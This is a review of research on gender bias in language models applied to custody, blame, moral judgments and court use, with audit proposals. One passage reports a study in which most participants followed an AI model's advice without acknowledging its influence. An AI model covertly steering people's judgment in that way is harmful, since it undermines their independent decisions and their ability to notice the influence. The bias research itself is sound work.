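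Every prompt also included a problem, so the test does not show how the models would divide time between two parents when neither had one. The closest cases are depression and secret debts, for which Adam and Eve each received between 47 and 51 per cent on average. These near-equal splits are closer to the Czech Constitutional Court's preference for alternating care than to the custody statistics, in which mothers still receive sole custody in most cases.

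### Blame in personal conflicts

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond to bad behaviour outside a legal setting. It introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 situations in which the user admits to wronging someone and asks for the model's opinion. In one, the user runs a small bee farm with a partner and has spent money they needed for the bees' winter food. Each situation has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

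The researchers gave the situations to ten models. They also used one of the models, Gemini-3-Pro, to record features of all the answers, including its own, such as the number of condemning words and whether the answer put all the blame on the user.

In conflicts between partners, the answers put full blame on men an average of 23 percentage points more often than on women. Answers to men contained about three more condemning words and showed less empathy than answers to women. The differences went in this direction for all ten models. In public conflicts, such as disputes at work, the gap in full blame was only about 6 points.

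Gemini-3-Pro may have affected these numbers if it is harsher towards men. An answer that mentions "your girlfriend" suggests that the user is a man, so it could have rated such answers as more blaming. A model might also treat a man's aggression as more dangerous because men are stronger on average. That could affect the situations involving physical force, but it would not explain the difference in the situation about money for a bee farm.

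The conflicts between partners have a more basic problem, because both people's genders change between the two versions. A man wrongs his girlfriend in one, and a woman wrongs her boyfriend in the other. The gap could mean that models are more lenient towards women who behave badly, or that they judge bad behaviour more harshly when the person wronged is a woman. In the public conflicts, only the user's gender changes. The smaller gap there is consistent with the other person's gender mattering, but the situations also differ in other ways.

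Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separated the two explanations. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, and used a language model to rewrite each post in four versions, covering every combination of a male or female writer and a male or female opponent. Four models then decided whether the writer was to blame.

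The opponent's gender affected the odds of the writer being blamed more than the writer's own gender did. Making the writer a woman reduced the odds by 9 to 52 per cent, depending on the model. Making the opponent a woman multiplied them by 2.7 to 9.2. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. At the highest figure, a writer with a 10 per cent chance of blame when the opponent was a man would have about a 51 per cent chance when the opponent was a woman.

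Few posts are that finely balanced, so the overall effect was much smaller. Changing one person's gender altered the verdict in 10.7 per cent of comparisons for GPT-5 mini, which had the multiplier of 9.2. The change favoured the woman in 7.8 per cent of comparisons and the man in 2.9 per cent, a net effect of 4.8 per cent after rounding. Some of the changes were random, since GPT-5 mini did not always give the same verdict when the researchers repeated a question.

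If the GAMA-Bench models behave the same way, much of their 23-point gap may come from the partner being a woman. Si and colleagues could test this by adding same-sex couples, so that a man wrongs his boyfriend in one version and his girlfriend in another.

The same pattern does not clearly appear in sentencing. In JudiFair, the victim's gender affected the sentences given by at least three models. When the victim was a woman, two models gave longer sentences, by 1 and 5 per cent, and the third gave sentences about 1 per cent shorter. The contrast may not be due to the task alone, because the studies used mostly different models, but it is still a reason not to predict a model's sentences from how it judges arguments between couples.

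### Judgments about what people deserve

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) used much shorter texts. They took 550 sentences about what someone deserves, such as a pay rise for hard work, and wrote each in 27 versions with different pronouns, names and genders. They asked nine models to answer 1 for fair or 0 for unfair.

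All nine models judged claims about men to be fair less often than claims about women. The gap was 9 percentage points for Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, the most accurate model, and ranged from 2 to 14 points for the others. Most models favoured claims about non-binary people even more than claims about women.

This does not mean that the models were more accurate about women. Half of the original claims were unfair, so a model that accepts more claims will accept more unfair ones. Grok was right on 77 per cent of the claims about women and 75 per cent of those about men, a difference that could be due to chance.

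Grok also judged claims about "you" to be fair 10 percentage points less often than other claims, and claims about "I" 5 points less often than claims about a third person. If legal questions work the same way, a client who asks "Do I deserve a share of the house?" might get a less favourable answer than a lawyer who asks the same question about "her". Researchers who test models' legal advice should therefore vary the wording of the question as well as the gender.

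### Relevance to legal advice

Of these tests, GAMA-Bench is the closest to a conversation someone might have with a chatbot during a separation. It gives some reason to expect that a man who describes his own bad behaviour will get a harsher reply than a woman who describes the same thing. A harsher reply could discourage him from seeking custody, as low expectations discouraged some Czech fathers. None of the researchers tested what users did after reading the answers.

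The blame studies are weaker evidence about how a model would predict court decisions. Deciding who behaved worse in an argument is different from applying the best-interests test, and a model might blame a father for the separation but still recommend equal time with the children. Sharma and colleagues also found that the effect of the opponent's gender was weaker in family conflicts than in conflicts about relationships or communication.

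The test sentences that Fernandes and colleagues used resemble legal advice even less. They contain no evidence, no opposing side and no law, and the models could not explain their answers or ask for more facts.

A more useful test would describe the same dispute to a model with the parties' genders swapped, and ask who is to blame and what a court is likely to order. If gender changed only the answer about blame, the bias would mainly affect the tone of the advice. If it also changed the predicted order, a user might settle for less than a court would have given.

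### Older and newer models

Most of the evidence on legal tasks comes from older or smaller models. The JudiFair models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized. Hu and colleagues found no link between a model's release date and its number of biases, but about a year is too short to show much of a trend. The Czech researchers used GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are smaller or faster versions of more capable systems. The October 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues also used older or smaller models.

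GAMA-Bench has the most recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also includes older and newer models from the same developers. The gap in how often the answers put full blame on men and women in conflicts between partners was:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 26 points | GPT-5.4: 22 points |
| Google | Gemini-2.5-Pro: 21 points | Gemini-3-Pro: 22 points |
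| Alibaba | Qwen3: 33 points | Qwen3.5: 18 points |

The gap shrank considerably in Alibaba's models and changed little in OpenAI's and Google's. Si and colleagues also report that the gap persisted in models of different sizes and in those that reason step by step before answering. The bias therefore remained in more capable models as of mid-2026.

None of these five studies covers a model released since July 2026. Hu and colleagues have published their testing software, so other researchers could repeat the sentencing test on current models.

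## How courts use these tools and what checks exist

Judges use AI mainly to search, summarise, transcribe and check text. In England and Wales, the judiciary forbids judges to let AI decide a case. American courts have used risk scores for years. These scores come closest to machine advice on an outcome, and they seem to change judges' decisions only slightly. Researchers know less about how judges respond to summaries and drafts from language models. Most official guidance contains general warnings about bias but no method for testing for it.

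### Tools in use, pilots and proposals

Some of the best figures on judges' use of AI come from American federal courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley and Linna, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 502 randomly chosen judges, of whom 112 replied. Of those who replied, 61.6 per cent used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 17 per cent used one weekly and 5.4 per cent daily, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Thirty per cent used AI for legal research, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when to rely on legal AI. Judges who use AI may have been more willing to answer. The share among all 502 would be 14 per cent if none of the judges who didn't reply used AI, and 91 per cent if all of them did.

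In England and Wales, the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check them for clarity and consistency, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). Other uses are still at the trial stage. Pilots have covered summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, according to Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026). In June 2026 the government announced a trial of AI assistants for Crown Court judges, which would analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*.

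Fortune (2024) reported that judges in Argentina were using language models to summarise their decisions in plain language, and that India's Supreme Court was using AI to translate legal documents. Brazil's government had begun using ChatGPT to analyse ongoing cases and flag lawsuits that needed action.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges in England and Wales that chatbots may be the only source of advice for some litigants without lawyers, who rarely have the skills to check the answers. Under the same guidance, lawyers who use AI responsibly need not mention it, though this depends on the context. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact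 and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

Studies of risk scores and language models have measured gender bias in the tools' output but have not traced it to a particular ruling. The defendant in *State v. Loomis* could not prove that the judge had relied on gender, and such reliance will often be harder to prove when a judge uses a language model. Judges in England and Wales generally do not have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so readers may not know that a judge used AI.

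### From a summary to a ruling

A hypothetical English custody case shows where bias could enter and who might notice it:

1. The mother and father each write a statement, perhaps with a chatbot's help. The chatbot may add stereotyped wording that neither parent would have chosen.
2. An approved tool summarises the file for the judge. It includes the mother's school runs but leaves out the father's.
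3. The judge reads the summary and then the documents. The guidance says judges must always read the underlying documents, so this is the best chance to catch the omission. A judge who is short of time may look mainly for the passages that the summary mentions.
4. The judge writes that the mother did most of the childcare. The omission has now become a finding of fact.
5. The father considers an appeal. He can argue that the judge overlooked his evidence, but he has never seen the summary and does not know that it was the cause.

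Giving both parents the summary before the hearing would add a check between the second and third steps. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* supports this in general terms, since it includes "contestability", the ability to challenge a decision.

Risk scores are easier to challenge in one respect, because a defendant may at least know what the score was, as Loomis did.

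Researchers at University College Dublin found that explaining how an AI tool works increased people's trust in unfavourable AI-assisted rulings and reduced their intention to appeal, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. That is welcome if the ruling is sound, but if the tool was biased, it weakens appeals as the last check.

### Whether judges follow machine advice

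The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment with the PSA, the pretrial risk tool. Researchers randomly chose which of 1,891 cases would include its recommendation. *Man and machine* reports that judges who received the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time. They would have reached many of the same decisions without it, so this figure does not measure how many decisions the tool changed. The tool did not significantly change the rates of wrongly strict or wrongly lenient decisions, for men or for women.

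*Gender Bias in Judicial Algorithms*, Kraft-Buchman's expert paper for UN Women, reaches a different conclusion about what appears to be the same experiment. Kraft-Buchman writes that the tool seemed to reduce gender fairness by encouraging leniency towards women and harsher treatment of men. Both accounts could be right, since decisions can shift a little without a significant change in error rates. But the experiment was too small to measure a modest gender effect precisely, so it supports neither a confident claim of harm nor one of neutrality.

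Judges also follow the tools' advice selectively. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges would depart from a sentencing tool's recommendation, and that the tool's influence declined over time. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others made worse ones. This was partly because the latter jailed people with out-of-state addresses, even though such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

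Judges can create a gender gap by overriding a tool more often for one gender, even if the tool itself has no gap. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women with the same records. Judges accept all of those recommendations, but they also release 20 of the other 40 women and only 8 of the other 40 men. In total, they release 80 women and 68 men, a gap that testing only the tool would not reveal.

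*Man and machine* concludes that there is little sign so far of judges relying too heavily on risk scores. But a language model could be more persuasive than a score, because it gives reasons in fluent prose rather than a bare number or label. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86 per cent of participants in an Anthropic study followed advice from the company's model Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged its influence. Judges may be more sceptical than those participants, but if they are not, asking them whether a tool influenced a ruling will reveal little.

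The design of an experiment can also affect how large a tool's effect appears to be. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how judges' responsiveness to predictions varies with the experimenters' choices. For example, a judge who sees scores in half of the cases might start to think the same way about the other half. The two groups of decisions would then look alike, and the experiment would understate the tool's effect.

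### AI judges and skilled advocates

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had language models decide cases themselves. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was clearly wrong. Four models wrote a total of 1,200 arguments, covering both sides. Suttle and Lillis then gave pairs of opposing arguments by different models to 20 model configurations acting as judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

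Each advocate model argued for randomly chosen sides. If a judge model ignored the quality of the arguments, every advocate would therefore win about half the time. For two advocates, the researchers measured persuadability as:

|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won, and n is the total number of cases. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases and the other wins 25, the result is 0.25, meaning that the stronger advocate's win rate was 25 percentage points above 50%.

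All 20 set-ups were persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63 to over 90 per cent of the time. Larger models tended to be less persuadable. The stronger advocate won about 60 to 63 per cent of cases before the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compared with 66 to 70 per cent before DeepSeek's.

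A model that cannot tell good arguments from bad ones and picks a winner at random would score close to zero, so a low score is not always a good sign. A skilled advocate can also sway human judges, so these numbers do not show that software is worse.

The experiment did not vary gender, but its results suggest how a gender gap could arise indirectly. In a divorce, the richer spouse could pay for a better lawyer or AI tool. Where that is usually the husband, a persuadable model would favour husbands on average, even if gender itself had no effect on its output. A swapped-gender test would miss this because it keeps the quality of the arguments the same. Suttle said the results raise worries about reliability and fairness, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*.

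### The case for automation

One argument for automation is that human judges are inconsistent. *Man and machine* describes a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. In simulations, following an algorithm could have reduced either crime, mostly failures to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Even a program trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it smoothed out their erratic decisions, but it would not have removed a gender bias that most of them shared.

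Language models may also follow the law more closely than human judges do. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with human judges and found that a language model applied precedent more accurately than the judges had. But the model's approach resembled that of law students, and the paper does not settle whether this made it a better judge. Following precedent more closely could reduce the effect of sympathy based on gender, but if the precedents contain stereotypes, the model may follow those too.

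Courts also have more work than they can do carefully. American courts review millions of default judgments a year, in which the plaintiff wins because the defendant did not respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave 66 law students cases to check against the legal requirements. An AI assistant that cited its sources reduced errors by up to 62 per cent and time by up to 34 per cent on the requirements that took the most document searching. People who cannot afford a lawyer could benefit from such checks without using the tool themselves.

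Speed alone is a poor measure of how well these tools work. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI-assisted tools in Argentina increased case processing by nearly 300 per cent, a figure that does not measure the quality of the decisions. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, describes a review that found that evaluations of AI in the justice system measure efficiency but not whether the tools help people with their legal problems.

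Software can also find bias that people miss. In the study of American death penalty trials, a program flagged stereotyped passages that trained assistants had overlooked. A judge who already uses a chatbot to check a draft for inconsistencies could also ask whether the draft applies the same standard to the mother and father. This is safer than asking the chatbot for a decision. The chatbot may have its own biases, but the judge can compare its suggestions with the draft and reject bad ones.

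### What the rules require

The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of high-risk AI, including AI that courts use to help research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight among these duties. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

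The data duties are the most directly relevant to gender. Developers must use data that adequately represent the people the tool will affect, and must check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This should help more with ethnicity and health than with gender, because EU data protection law gives special protection to data about ethnicity and health but not gender.

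The Act has several gaps. Its category for courts does not cover a chatbot that a parent consults at home or a forecasting tool that a law firm buys. Developers of summary tools might argue that their products only do preparatory work, which the Act can exempt if that work does not materially influence decisions. The Act also sets no limit on how far a tool's answers may differ between men and women.

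The judiciary's 2025 guidance for England and Wales says that AI output will "inevitably reflect errors and biases in its training data" and tells judges to correct for this, with help from a handbook on equal treatment. It approves of careful use of AI for summaries but does not recommend it for legal analysis, or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. However, it does not mention gender or require any test for bias. A judge who reads one summary at a time is unlikely to notice that a tool omits slightly more about fathers than about mothers, because the pattern appears only across many cases.

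The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, adds some central control. It bars AI from determining outcomes or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. Judges may use only approved tools, and a steering group must consider legal and ethical issues before a new one goes into use. The group would be well placed to require tests for gender bias.

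American practice varies from court to court. July 2025 interim guidance for the federal courts warned against delegating decisions to AI and encouraged courts to set their own policies. In the survey of federal judges, about a third permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, 20 per cent prohibited it and nearly 18 per cent discouraged it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Similar cases in the same courthouse may therefore go to judges with opposite rules.

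UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has published non-binding guidelines on AI use for courts worldwide. In them, it asks court authorities to assess periodically how their members use AI and stresses the need to prevent bias against vulnerable groups, according to Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*. It also calls for human oversight and for systems that outsiders can audit, according to CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. UNESCO's training for judges addresses gender more directly, with a module on AI and women's rights. In April 2026, senior women judges from across Africa adopted the Johannesburg Declaration, which calls for AI to advance women's rights, safety and equality.

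Most of these rules rely on a human judge as the main safeguard. Satterthwaite (2025), the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, goes further and says the right to an impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. A human can take responsibility for a decision and explain it. But the research on sentencing and custody gives little reason to think a judge will reliably notice a gender bias in a tool, especially if the bias matches the judge's own assumptions.

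### Limits on access to judgments

Auditors need court records to find out whether a tool has made decisions more or less equal. France's ban on analysing named judges still allows researchers to swap the genders in a case and run it through a tool, or to compare results across courts. But measuring in-group bias or gender slant requires linking rulings to individual judges, and anyone who checked Zambrano's anonymised results against the real judges would risk breaking the law.

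Chinese courts now make fewer of their records public. A 2016 rule bans publishing divorce decisions online, so someone testing a divorce tool today would have to compare it with public rulings that are ten years old, and would not know whether judges now rule differently. The number of judgments of all kinds that courts posted on the national website also fell by almost half between 2020 and 2022.

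There are good reasons for some of these limits. Divorce judgments contain private details about children, violence and money, and ranking judges could expose them to pressure. Courts could protect privacy and still allow audits if they gave approved researchers secure access to complete records, with codes instead of names. The records should include unpublished rulings and settlements.

### A workable audit

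An audit should first test the tool on its own, because this takes few resources, and then test how judges use it. The auditors should be independent of the developer and decide in advance how large a gap would stop the release.

The auditors take 1,000 real files from the court that will use the tool and make a copy of each with the genders reversed. They also swap some proxies for gender, for instance by having the father take parental leave in half of the files. They set aside cases in which gender is legally relevant, such as dismissal during pregnancy, for experts to review by hand.

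Each version should go through the tool several times, because a model can change its answer at random. If the swap changes the recommendation in 70 cases, 50 in the mother's favour and 20 in the father's, the net effect is 30 cases, or 3 per cent. If the tool had no gender bias, a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

**2. Error rates by gender.** For a forecast, the auditors compare how often the tool is wrong about real men and real women, and check whether the same score means the same risk for both. For a summary, experts list the important facts about each parent and count how many the tool leaves out. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between omission rates of 10 and 15 per cent, they would need about 700 facts about mothers and 700 about fathers across all the files. They would need more if omissions tend to cluster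 in the same files.

**3. Comparison with current decisions.** A tool with some bias could still be an improvement if unaided judges are more biased. To find out, a court can randomly decide which cases will use the tool. Suppose these are the results:

| | Mothers' requests granted | Fathers' requests granted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| With the tool | 64% | 49% | 15 points |

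Mothers may have had stronger cases, which could justify the original 10-point gap. But the two groups of cases are alike on average, so the extra 5 points must come from the tool or from chance. This lets the auditors measure the tool's effect without knowing how biased the judges are.

The court would need about 12,000 cases, divided equally between mothers and fathers, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point change in the gap between them. The PSA experiment had 1,891 cases. A single court could rarely run a trial that large, so several courts would have to pool their results.

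**4. Monitoring after release.** The court should keep each output, the tool version that produced it, and any changes the judge made, so auditors can check whether judges override the tool more often for one gender. Auditors should repeat the swapped-gender test whenever the developer updates the model, since even two models from the same company can show opposite gender biases in sentencing. Draft guidelines on the Council of Europe's website propose pilots, metrics and the ability to reverse course. To reverse course, a court must be able to return to its old procedure when a gap exceeds the agreed limit, and must know which past cases to review.
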